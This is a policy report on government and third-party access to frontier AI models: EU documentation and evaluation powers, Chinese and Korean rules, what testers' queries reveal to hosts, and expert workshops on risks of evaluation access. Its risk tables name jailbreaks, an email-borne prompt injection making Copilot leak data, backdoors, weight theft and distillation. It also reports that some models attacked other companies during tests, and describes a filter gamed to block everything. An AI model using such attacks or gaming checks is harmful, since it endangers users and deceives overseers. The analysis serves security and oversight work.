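| How the developer chose and cleaned its data | About 600 words | The same | The 300 words on cleaning | High if the answer is specific |
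| Training compute | Two significant figures | Nearest power of ten | Nothing | Moderate |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as 3 to 6 months | Nothing | Moderate |
| Parameter count | Two significant figures | A range, the highest being over 1 trillion | The same range | Moderate |
| Architecture and design | About 120 words | The same | About 20 words | Low |
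| Data sources | Broad categories, such as web crawling or user data | The same | The same | Low |
| Security measures | Not on the Form | Not on the Form | Nothing | Low for a rival, high for a thief |

Training methods come first because, as Maienza points out in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, an AI developer's competitive edge often lies in how it trains its systems and not in the source code. The Form asks for about 400 words on the training process. Its sample answer, from which a rival would learn nothing, describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word using a standard optimiser, and then trains on human preferences. A truthful answer about a leading model might mention one unusual step, and that sentence could be more useful to a rival than all the numbers on the Form. But the developer writes the answer and can easily be vague in 400 words. DeepSeek's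 paper on R1 already gives more detail about its training than the Form asks for.

A model's size is less valuable to a rival but much harder to keep vague. An outsider's estimate of the parameter count can be wrong by a factor of three, while the AI Office can ask for the count to two significant figures. An official with the forms for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could see whether OpenAI had simply made the newer model bigger, which the British cyber results can't show.

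National authorities are supposed to get only rough figures, but the Form also gives them numbers from which they could work out better ones. They can see, to two significant figures, how much computation the model needs for a standard task, along with a description of the task. To write one token, a model performs roughly two operations for each parameter it uses, one multiplication and one addition. If C is the computation and T the number of tokens written, then

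parameters used per token ≈ C ÷ 2T

The Form's examples for these two items are 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations and a task of 100,000 tokens. If both figures described the same model, it would use about 2.6 trillion parameters per token, although the Form's size range would show only that it had more than 1 trillion. The formula ignores some overheads, and for a mixture-of-experts model it gives the active parameters instead of the total. Energy use creates a similar problem because national authorities receive it to two significant figures. An official who knew which chips the developer used could estimate the training compute much more closely than to the nearest power of ten.

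Chip use is the most sensitive information on the Form for a Chinese developer. The AI Office can ask how many days of work each type of chip did, and the Form gives Nvidia's A100 and H100 as examples. The United States restricts sales of both to China, so a truthful answer could show whether a company had used chips it was not supposed to have. American export officials would be far more interested in that than any rival developer would be. The AI Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under certain conditions, so a Chinese company has a reason to be careful with its answer even if it trusts the Commission.

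Rivals can learn more about a developer's data from the public summary than from the Form. The Form has tick-boxes for broad sources, while the summary's template calls for the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected from them. Margoni and King (2026) explain that the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. Competitors can read it too, but a list of websites doesn't show how the developer filtered the text or what proportions it used, and those choices are harder to copy.

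Some European companies want more disclosure. appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* criticized an early draft for withholding the architecture, data management practices and energy use from downstream companies. The final Form gives them short descriptions of the architecture and data cleaning, but still nothing on energy use.

Most information about security reaches the AI Office in reports that developers send without being asked. Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security promise to send one for each model with systemic risk by about the time it goes on sale. The report covers their security measures and the risks they found. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that it must also include a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. The chapter lets developers redact these reports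 where their own country's national security laws require it. If the US government classified a finding about an American model, the AI Office might therefore receive the report without it.

### Compulsory information and compulsory tests

The EU can demand more than the Form covers. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation or "any additional information" it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to provide the same. The Commission could legally request the full recipe of a reinforcement learning run if it could show that it needed the recipe to assess compliance. It could more easily justify asking whether the developer had graded the model's reasoning traces during training, which affects how far a tester can trust those traces.

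If a developer's answers aren't enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, so 27 governments could learn which model it is concerned about before the test begins.

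*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, goes much further than any published voluntary arrangement. The European Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. This access can extend to every level available to the developer's own employees. The regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the purpose of the test, but does not specify whether a copy of the weights could leave the developer's servers.

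The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. UK AISI can only ask companies to do this. The same regulation weakens a developer's other defence, which is to count and cap the tester's queries. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the service, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. A developer could still argue for a cap well above what the tests need. Without a cap, it would have to rely on legal promises to stop an evaluator from collecting enough outputs to train another model.

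Those promises are fairly detailed for the outside experts the Commission may hire. The Commission must consider whether an expert has shared owners, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must promise confidentiality and maintain security procedures, and the Commission can dismiss any who fail to. A developer may object to an expert but has no veto. An American company could reasonably worry about an expert who worked for the French developer Mistral 18 months earlier, but qualified people who have never worked in the industry may be hard to find.

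### The first enforcement actions

Before August 2026, EU officials had to rely on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including through fines. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

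The Commission sent its first formal requests within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which may be a mistake or the date of a later batch. It describes two sets of requests. One asked about training data and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other asked about security, independent testing, and how companies monitor models after release.

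The second set matters more here because it covers how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, which the Form leaves out. According to cash.ch, OpenAI and Anthropic received it after both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. If the replies are thorough, the AI Office now has descriptions of how some of the world's leading developers protect their models.

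Enforcement had not gone much further by the autumn. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing models and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 October Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that officials were still reviewing the replies, including those from Chinese companies. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and the Commission had not announced any violations or penalties under the Act.

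### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would slow innovation and Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. The Form is in a chapter that xAI rejected, but the chapter it signed covers the security reports, which would be more useful to a thief than the Form.

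According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the Code. They don't seem to have explained why. The reasons Meta and xAI gave were not about espionage or hacking. Most of the companies with the most to lose from a leak signed the whole Code, so they evidently consider the risk tolerable, or at least preferable to not signing.

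A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other way. It also loses the Form with its short recommended answers, and might end up disclosing more. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

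### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Under Article 19, officials can ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

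A company usually applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its labelling rules, a list of the keywords it blocks and a set of test questions. Officials can then test the service themselves. This all happens before the service opens to the public, so Chinese regulators see a model earlier than European regulators usually do.

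A foreign provider would have to submit the same material as a Chinese one, which would reveal where its data came from and how its filters work. The published rules don't require model weights. These requirements are mostly hypothetical for the leading American companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. In a 2024 technical document, a Chinese standards committee also told companies building on another developer's model to use one that had already been filed, which in practice excluded most foreign models.

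The same document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, is an unusually open statement of what a government wants to test. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A national standard with the same general approach has since replaced the document.

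An annex lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the government, separatism, and damage to the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and answers that are too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The model also mustn't avoid permitted questions, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, evidently because the authorities don't want chatbots to refuse to discuss the country.

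Foreign governments learn all this without filing anything, and the priorities are unlikely to surprise anyone familiar with Chinese censorship. The keyword lists would be more revealing, because they show how companies interpret the categories from month to month, but the companies and the regulator keep them private. A foreign provider going through the process might learn the most from officials' objections to its own list.

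South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires less documentation. Developers of the most advanced models, generally those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, must assess and reduce the models' risks and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who is responsible for submitting the results. The government has promised at least a year without fines. The law has no equivalent of the Form's questions about data and training methods, so the submissions would reveal little to a rival about how to build a model.

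### The trade-secret objection

Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, addresses developers' worry about handing over documents. It binds the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only what is strictly necessary, secure what they receive, and delete it once they no longer need it. The rule's exceptions, taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, include disclosures that expose wrongdoing in the public interest, so a whistleblower could sometimes lawfully reveal a developer's documents. Margoni and King read the Act as making transparency and secrecy limit each other, with neither always taking priority.

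Oxford Law Blogs (2025) raises the opposite concern, that developers will use trade secrecy to obstruct enforcement. The implementing regulation addresses this in formal proceedings, which may lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and to supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A developer that marks everything secret without explanation could therefore lose protection even for the few pages that deserve it.

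Confidentiality rules also have to cover many possible readers. The scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48, can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer and share it with the panel. This requires due regard for trade secrets, according to Springlex's copy of the rule, *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025). Authorities in all 27 member states may receive items from the Form. The Commission may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements with it.

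A company facing a fine can see documents that other companies gave the Commission. Its employees get only redacted versions, but outside lawyers and technical experts whom it names in advance can usually read the full text. They must not pass on what they read or use it for anything except the case. An expert who joins the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must report this and give assurances about the documents. The expert may still remember a useful training technique, a problem that lawyers and regulators have experience with from competition cases.

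The Form's lack of detail protects trade secrets better than any of these rules. A leaked Form would give a rival the scale of a model and a few sentences about its training, and the scale would matter less once the developer released a newer model. On this evidence, the trade-secret objection to ordinary documentation is weak.

The objection is much stronger for security documents, because a confidentiality rule binds officials but does not stop hackers. In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, an EU regulator, and took documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted, as the law required, for approval of their covid vaccine. Some of the stolen files appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said that whoever released them had altered some of the emails. A rival would have needed a great deal of other knowledge to make the vaccine from those files, and the same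 is probably true of copying a model from a Model Documentation Form. But a description of how a developer guards its weights would help a thief directly, at least until the developer changed its defences.

The AI Office is a more tempting target than any one developer, because one break-in could expose the defences of several companies. It is also small, and only 40 of its staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. When journalists asked how the Commission would secure access to an AI model, a spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder. The Commission's plans for secure test environments are more reassuring, but they cover models, not the filing system that holds companies' answers.

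The Commission could reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive documents with the developer. Its staff could read a developer's security plans on the developer's premises or through a viewing system that the developer runs, and take away only their conclusions. The implementing regulation has a similar arrangement for lawyers, who may have to read some documents at the Commission's offices. But it makes digital transmission the default for documents sent to the Commission.

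## What test queries tell the host about the tester's priorities

Unlike a demand for documents, a government's test of a model on the developer's servers also gives the developer information, because the developer receives every question the tester asks. If the developer kept and studied those questions, it could try to work out which threats the tester's government takes most seriously, and the host state might then learn this too.

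### What reaches the host

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the developer, but the developer's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The host can then read the prompt and any files or background instructions the tester sends with it.

Tests in which the model acts as an agent reveal much more to the host than lists of questions do. A model attacking a practice network writes tool calls, which are requests to run particular commands. The tester's software runs each command on the tester's machines and sends the output back to the model in the next prompt. By the end of a run, the host has received a description of every machine the model found and every defence it met.

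The tester can keep its scoring code private, but it may reveal its scoring criteria if it uses a language model as a grader. The AI Security Institute uses language models as automatic graders and gives them rubrics written by subject experts. If a grader runs on a company's servers, that company receives the rubric, which states what the tester counts as a dangerous answer.

A host could draw several conclusions from this material, though each pattern could also have an innocent cause.

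| What the host sees | What it might conclude | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many questions on one topic | The government fears this threat most | The model's results on this topic are noisier, so the tester needs more questions |
| Particular software in a simulated network | The government relies on these systems | These systems are the easiest to simulate |
| Prompts in a particular language | The government worries about groups that speak it | The tester is checking whether safeguards work outside English |
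| Prompts that read like a beginner's | The government expects amateur attackers | The tester sends expert prompts as well and is comparing the two |
| A switch from automatic to manual testing | The model crossed a threshold that alarms the tester | The tester found a mistake in its own test |

UK AISI's published methods make it easier for a host to infer the institute's priorities from its queries. The institute says that when it is worried about inexperienced attackers, its prompts should imitate their limited knowledge, and that it could take such prompts from recordings of real users. It also says that it follows up surprising results in quick automated tests with slower manual work. A host that has read this and then sees manual testing begin on one topic can guess which result surprised the testers.

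The number of questions is a poor guide to how worried a tester is. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, the standard error of that share after n questions is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A tester needs 100 questions to estimate a model's accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points on a topic where the model is right half the time, but only 19 on a topic where it is right 95% of the time. A tester that cared equally about both topics would therefore send about five times as many questions on the harder one.

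### Sorting thousands of queries

A host can analyse test queries without having analysts read every prompt. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. One model summarises what each conversation is about, and a second turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. An algorithm uses these numbers to group similar summaries, and another model writes a title for each group.

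The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a host could sort the 20,000 short answers from a large biology question set for about $10.

Clio also compares each language's share of a topic with its share of all conversations. This showed that Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than others to be about elder care. The same comparison on a tester's traffic would show which threats the tester checks in which languages.

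Clio normally discards small groups of conversations and removes summaries that contain private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off some of these protections so that a few authorised staff can trace results to particular accounts. These investigations also cover some of the prompts that other software sends to the model through Anthropic's API. One investigation found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, a tester probably couldn't hide a test by rewording its questions or spreading them over many accounts.

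But Clio only finds patterns that appear in many conversations, and a tester might ask its most sensitive question just once. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool can't establish why someone made a request. The first limit matters less with an official tester, because the host knows which account is the tester's and its staff could read a few hundred transcripts themselves.

Anthropic's teams use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, across millions of conversations, according to the company's *Enabling independent research*. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that other providers have built similar tools. Three outside institutions tried Clio in 2026, but Anthropic gave them no data from API customers. Clio's safety investigations exclude trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts. Whether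 a host could use such a tool on a tester's queries therefore depends partly on the contract.

### Protecting the test and protecting the priorities

Bucknall and colleagues list what evaluators have reason to hide from a host: test questions, methods, metrics, and any content that is sensitive for national security. A developer that has the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then be a poor measure of how the model handles new problems.

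Testers need to protect their metrics because a developer that knows them can improve one number by making others worse. Suppose a tester sends a filter 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and measures only the share of harmful requests it catches. A developer that knew this could make the filter block everything, which would earn a perfect score while refusing 900 legitimate requests.

These are mostly threats to the integrity of the test, which is a separate matter from keeping the tester's priorities secret. Leaking a set of biology questions would ruin the test even if everyone already knew that the tester cared about biology. An institute that announced it was worried about attacks on water companies would reveal a priority without damaging any test. A tester can restore a test's integrity by writing new questions, but new questions on the same subject would reveal the same priority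 again.

The company and its government would also want different information. A company gains from knowing the questions, because a better score helps it sell the model, but it has little use for knowing what worries British officials. An intelligence service in the host state would want to know what worries those officials and would have little use for the questions themselves.

The public disputes over who may see test questions have all been about the integrity of the tests. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark kept their fully private questions away from OpenAI's o3, but concede that even the "semi-private" set they used instead "suffers from a risk of leakage". OpenAI didn't need a query log to see the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because it had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This became public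 around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and that a separate set remained hidden from the company.

Test questions also leak into training data, because developers train models on large parts of the internet, where many tests are published. This explains why testers are wary, but it isn't evidence that hosts study testers' queries. A puzzle benchmark also couldn't reveal much about its makers' priorities, because they publish what they are trying to measure.

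Some people think testers should hide less, because nobody can check whether a hidden test is any good. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling and suggest that testers keep national security tests private and be more open about the rest. An accreditation body could also vouch for evaluators whose tests the public can't see.

### Promises not to keep the questions

UK AISI has long wanted hosts not to log its tests, and developers have since made some commitments of this kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 zero data retention "where needed". The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying external evaluations use settings that prevent the company from storing their content. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's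 Code of Practice also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission.

The EU promise is the strongest because it covers analysis as well as storage. A host that stores nothing can still examine prompts as they arrive, as misuse filters are designed to do. When Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its classifiers, the classifiers had to process the testers' prompts to produce those scores. A host that promises not to store content may also still have billing records, which show how much the tester sent and when.

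A tester can't easily verify any of these promises. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving cryptographically that a host isn't keeping logs. Several earlier proposals for private testing protect only the host. In one, the model's owner must read and approve all the test code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the model, but both assume the owner sees the whole test. Secure enclaves are more promising. In a recent pilot of them, Google DeepMind could not see the testers' prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

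Contracts can also favour the host. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under these terms, the testers' own work product is OpenAI's confidential information. Testers also need written approval to publish anything, at least while the model is unreleased. The excerpts don't include a matching duty for OpenAI to keep the testers' questions secret, though the full contracts may. The agreements are with paid or subsidised suppliers, and a government institute can probably negotiate better terms.

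### Classified tests and withheld questions

A government can avoid relying on promises by running the test where the host's ordinary staff can't see it. NIST says that CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. Specialists from across the US government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST doesn't explain where the model runs in these tests or whether anyone at the company sees the prompts. If the model runs on a government network, the prompts could stay there, but the government would then hold a copy of the weights or something close to it.

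An agency can tell a company what it fears without handing over its secrets, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic. After testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, the agency gave the company a list of nuclear warning signs, written at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones. The company had to learn something about the agency's concerns to build the filter, but the agency chose what to tell it.

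This is easier when the tester and the host answer to the same government. A foreign institute would have to persuade an American company to install an unreleased model on a foreign classified network. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed such an arrangement when they described UK AISI's access. If a British nuclear agency wrote its own list of warning signs for Anthropic, it would also be telling a company under American jurisdiction what it feared.

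Testers can instead keep their most sensitive questions from the host. They could ask them only of open-weight models running on their own machines, though the results would not be direct evidence about the closed model. Or they could ask the closed model about something similar but harmless. The AI Security Institute says it might use such proxies when testing a dangerous ability directly would itself be dangerous. A proxy may also hide the real concern. For example, a simulated network can belong to a fictional company and reveal nothing about a real British one. But the less a proxy resembles the real threat, the less testers can learn about that threat from the score.

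### Hiding real questions among decoys

A tester could also hide its priorities by adding questions whose answers it doesn't need. Suppose an institute has 120 questions about law, 60 about medicine and 20 about farming, and doesn't want the host to see that law matters most. It can add medicine and farming questions until the three counts are equal.

| Topic | Real questions | Decoys | What the host sees |
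|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Medicine | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Farming | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 360 |

If every question costs the same, the test now costs 1.8 times as much. In general, the multiplier is the number of topics times the largest topic's share of the real questions, here 3 × 0.6. The host still learns that the institute cares about law, medicine and farming. To hide that too, the institute would have to add topics that don't interest it. Adding two would raise the total to 600 questions and triple the original cost.

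Money is rarely the obstacle to hiding real tests among decoys. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the hardest British cyber test, cost $168, so 160 decoy runs at that price would cost about $27,000. Making the decoys convincing is much harder. UK AISI and its partner spent five months building Zero Energy, and a decoy network that fooled a host's security engineers might take nearly as long. Copying questions from a public benchmark would take little work, but the host could recognise them.

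Equal counts also don't hide the timing of questions. If the model gives an alarming answer about law and the institute sends 30 follow-up questions within the hour, the host can see which answer mattered. The institute could send everything in random order at a steady rate, but then it couldn't follow up quickly, which is a serious loss when a test lasts only a few days. It could also invent follow-ups for the decoys, but that would take more staff time.

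The host can also learn from the total number of questions. If the institute sends 360 questions about one model and 900 about the next, the host may suspect that the institute is more worried about the second model, even if each set is divided evenly among topics. To hide this, the institute would have to send the larger number every time.

The institute's report to the host could still reveal the priorities that the decoys were meant to hide. If the report covers only law, the host knows that the other questions were less important. If the institute also writes up the decoy topics, the host may spend time fixing weaknesses that nobody was worried about. Decoys are also awkward for a host that limits queries to prevent distillation, since nearly half of the queries it would allow in this example are decoys. And they don't protect the integrity of the test, because the host still receives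 all 200 real questions.

### How much testers publish anyway

Decoys like these hide which broad topics a tester cares about, but most institutes already make those public. The AI Security Institute has published its main areas of testing, including biological misuse and cyberattacks. It has also described its types of test and publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to run them. A host that sorted the institute's prompts into those areas would have learned almost nothing new.

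METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) suggests that a private tester may worry more about the host's secrets than its own. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Details of unreleased models are among the most restricted, and only the researchers directly involved see them. More of METR's staff can see its own methods and tasks, and it eventually publishes much of this work. However, METR has less reason than a government body to hide which threats it studies.

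Government testers' secrets are in the details of the threats they study. UK AISI says that working out how an AI system could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular attackers and the routes they might take. Britain's worry about biological weapons is public, but a prompt that combined a particular agent, production method and type of attacker might reveal what its intelligence services believe. The same applies to tests built around a country's own infrastructure, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues count among the secrets that joint work could expose.

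The best protection is therefore to keep those details out of the prompts. A tester can accept the host seeing how many biology questions it asks, but it should be much more careful with the few scenarios that only someone with access to secret intelligence could have written.

### Whether a host state has used such knowledge

The published accounts of testing by OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and CAISI don't describe a host state learning a foreign tester's priorities from its queries or acting on them. The concern is based on what hosts are able to do.

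The closest public example is a set of requests, made outside testing, that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude. The requests exposed Chinese and Russian government business to Anthropic, which described it publicly, so the US government could read about it too. But the people who typed them apparently didn't know an American company would see them, whereas official testers know who runs the model and can choose their words accordingly.

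The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. An intelligence service that learned something useful from a tester's prompts would have good reason to keep it secret, and some American surveillance orders forbid the companies that receive them from disclosing the orders.

A host state may not need query logs to learn a close ally's priorities. The British and American institutes already test models together, so American officials can ask their British colleagues what worries them. The queries would reveal more if a Chinese institute tested a closed American model, or vice versa.

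Testers can run an open-weight model without showing their prompts to its developer, but if another company hosts the model, that company may still see them. UK AISI kept its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro from the Chinese developers by running the models on other companies' servers. Those companies could have read the prompts unless their contracts or technology prevented it. A tester keeps its prompts entirely private only if it runs the weights on its own machines.

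## Expert workshops on how evaluation access could be exploited

A tester can leak information without meaning to. Someone who steals its passwords or breaks into its computers may get whatever the host gave the tester, along with the tester's own questions and results. A host therefore has to judge a foreign institute's security as well as its government's intentions. Few testers have published anything about such thefts, so much of the evidence comes from experts who have thought through how they might happen.

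### The RUSI study

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on three online workshops that RUSI held between October and December 2025. The workshops and some separate consultations drew on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, governments, cybersecurity and policy research. The workshops covered the risks of outside evaluation, the risks of each type of access, and ways to reduce them.

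The study covers only testing of closed models, before and after release, by private evaluators and independent researchers. It leaves out government regulators, and UK AISI falls somewhere between the included and excluded groups. Google supported the project, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists members from METR and other organisations that test or audit AI. These people know the subject well, but they have an interest in the conclusion that testers can safely have more access if everyone adopts better controls.

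Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories and treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. They illustrate each category with a real case, but acknowledge that the cases don't necessarily involve evaluations.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Their illustration | Who had the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distills the model | DeepSeek's alleged distillation of OpenAI models | Customers |
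| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | US prosecutors' case against a former Google employee over AI data centre secrets | An employee |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | WormGPT, a criminal tool built on an open model | Anyone |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | A hidden instruction in an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data | Anyone who could send an email |
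| Credential compromise | Someone steals a login | Stolen tokens from a chatbot supplier, which opened Salesforce customers' data | A software supplier |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material becomes public by mistake | The weights of Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on BitTorrent in 2023 | Approved outside researchers |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | A folder of instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's models, which a contractor left open | A data contractor |

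Of these examples, the LLaMA leak is the closest to an evaluation, because Meta had sent the model to outside researchers before it leaked. The last example is weak because it involved a folder the contractor had misconfigured, not an old account that someone had kept.

The study also describes how one kind of access can lead to another. Simple mistakes, such as leaving a file exposed, take little skill to exploit. An attacker who finds a password that way might use it to reach more of the developer's systems, and eventually copy or alter the model. Distillation doesn't require these steps, because it can work with black-box access alone.

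### The access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access would help with each risk. "High" means the attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means the study gives no rating. The numbers are the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

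| Access | Theft | Recon­struction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weapon­isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers (1–2) | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals (2–3) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals (2–3) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
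| Settings and hidden instructions (1–2) | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data (2–3) | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results (1–2) | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections (1–2) | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Servers and hardware (2–3) | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

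The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous, because an attacker could tamper with the model for every later user. Hurel and colleagues rank queries and test results lowest, although settings is the only row in their matrix without a high rating. The matrix also has no rating for stolen logins in the tools row, which covers API keys (the passwords that let software use a model), although an earlier table in the study links the two.

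The access that OpenAI and Anthropic have described giving to government testers falls mostly in the matrix's rows for queries and test results, which suggests a fairly low risk. But the matrix has no row for helpful-only models. Someone who stole a login for one wouldn't need a jailbreak, so the theft would be more serious than the "medium" in the queries row implies.

Workshops can show that a route is plausible, but not how often attackers use it or how much their victims lose. They can also give developers and testers a common vocabulary and suggest which weaknesses to fix first. The ratings don't measure likelihood, and each cell has a single rating with no record of how much the experts disagreed. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want data from real evaluations to refine them.

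### What a thief would gain

Testers who want to be invited back have a reason to follow the rules, but thieves don't, and they could be working for a state that no American developer would invite. The US government could refuse China early access to a model and still lose some of the benefit of refusing if Chinese hackers broke into a British institute that was testing it.

The thief could use the model until someone noticed and cancelled the login. Stolen records would be useful for longer, because nobody can take them back. UK AISI's files presumably include transcripts of its successful attacks on Zero Energy and reports of safeguard weaknesses that companies may not yet have fixed. They also cover several competing developers, so one break-in could yield more than an attack on any single company. A fault at a shared tester can also affect more than one developer. In 2026, one flawed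 test scenario at the private testing company Irregular led to incidents involving several developers' models, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

The tester's government would bear some of the loss. A host sees an institute's security information only if it appears in a prompt, but a thief inside the institute might also find the intelligence on which the prompt was based.

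Theft of a model's weights can also undermine a test's conclusions. If testers can't get dangerous help from a version of the model without safety training, they may argue that attackers who have only the public version can't either. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that this argument depends on attackers never getting the same access as the testers, so preventing theft is critical.

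How much a tester adds to the overall risk depends on how many other people have access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with a login has a 0.1% chance of losing it in a given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss among n people is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 20 testers this is about 2%, and for 2,000 people at partner companies it is about 86%. Adding the testers to the partners would barely change the total, but before any partner has the model, the testers may account for most of the outside risk. The independence assumption also understates the risk from testers, because they share an employer and its computer systems, and one break-in could expose all their logins.

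### Access that nobody withdraws

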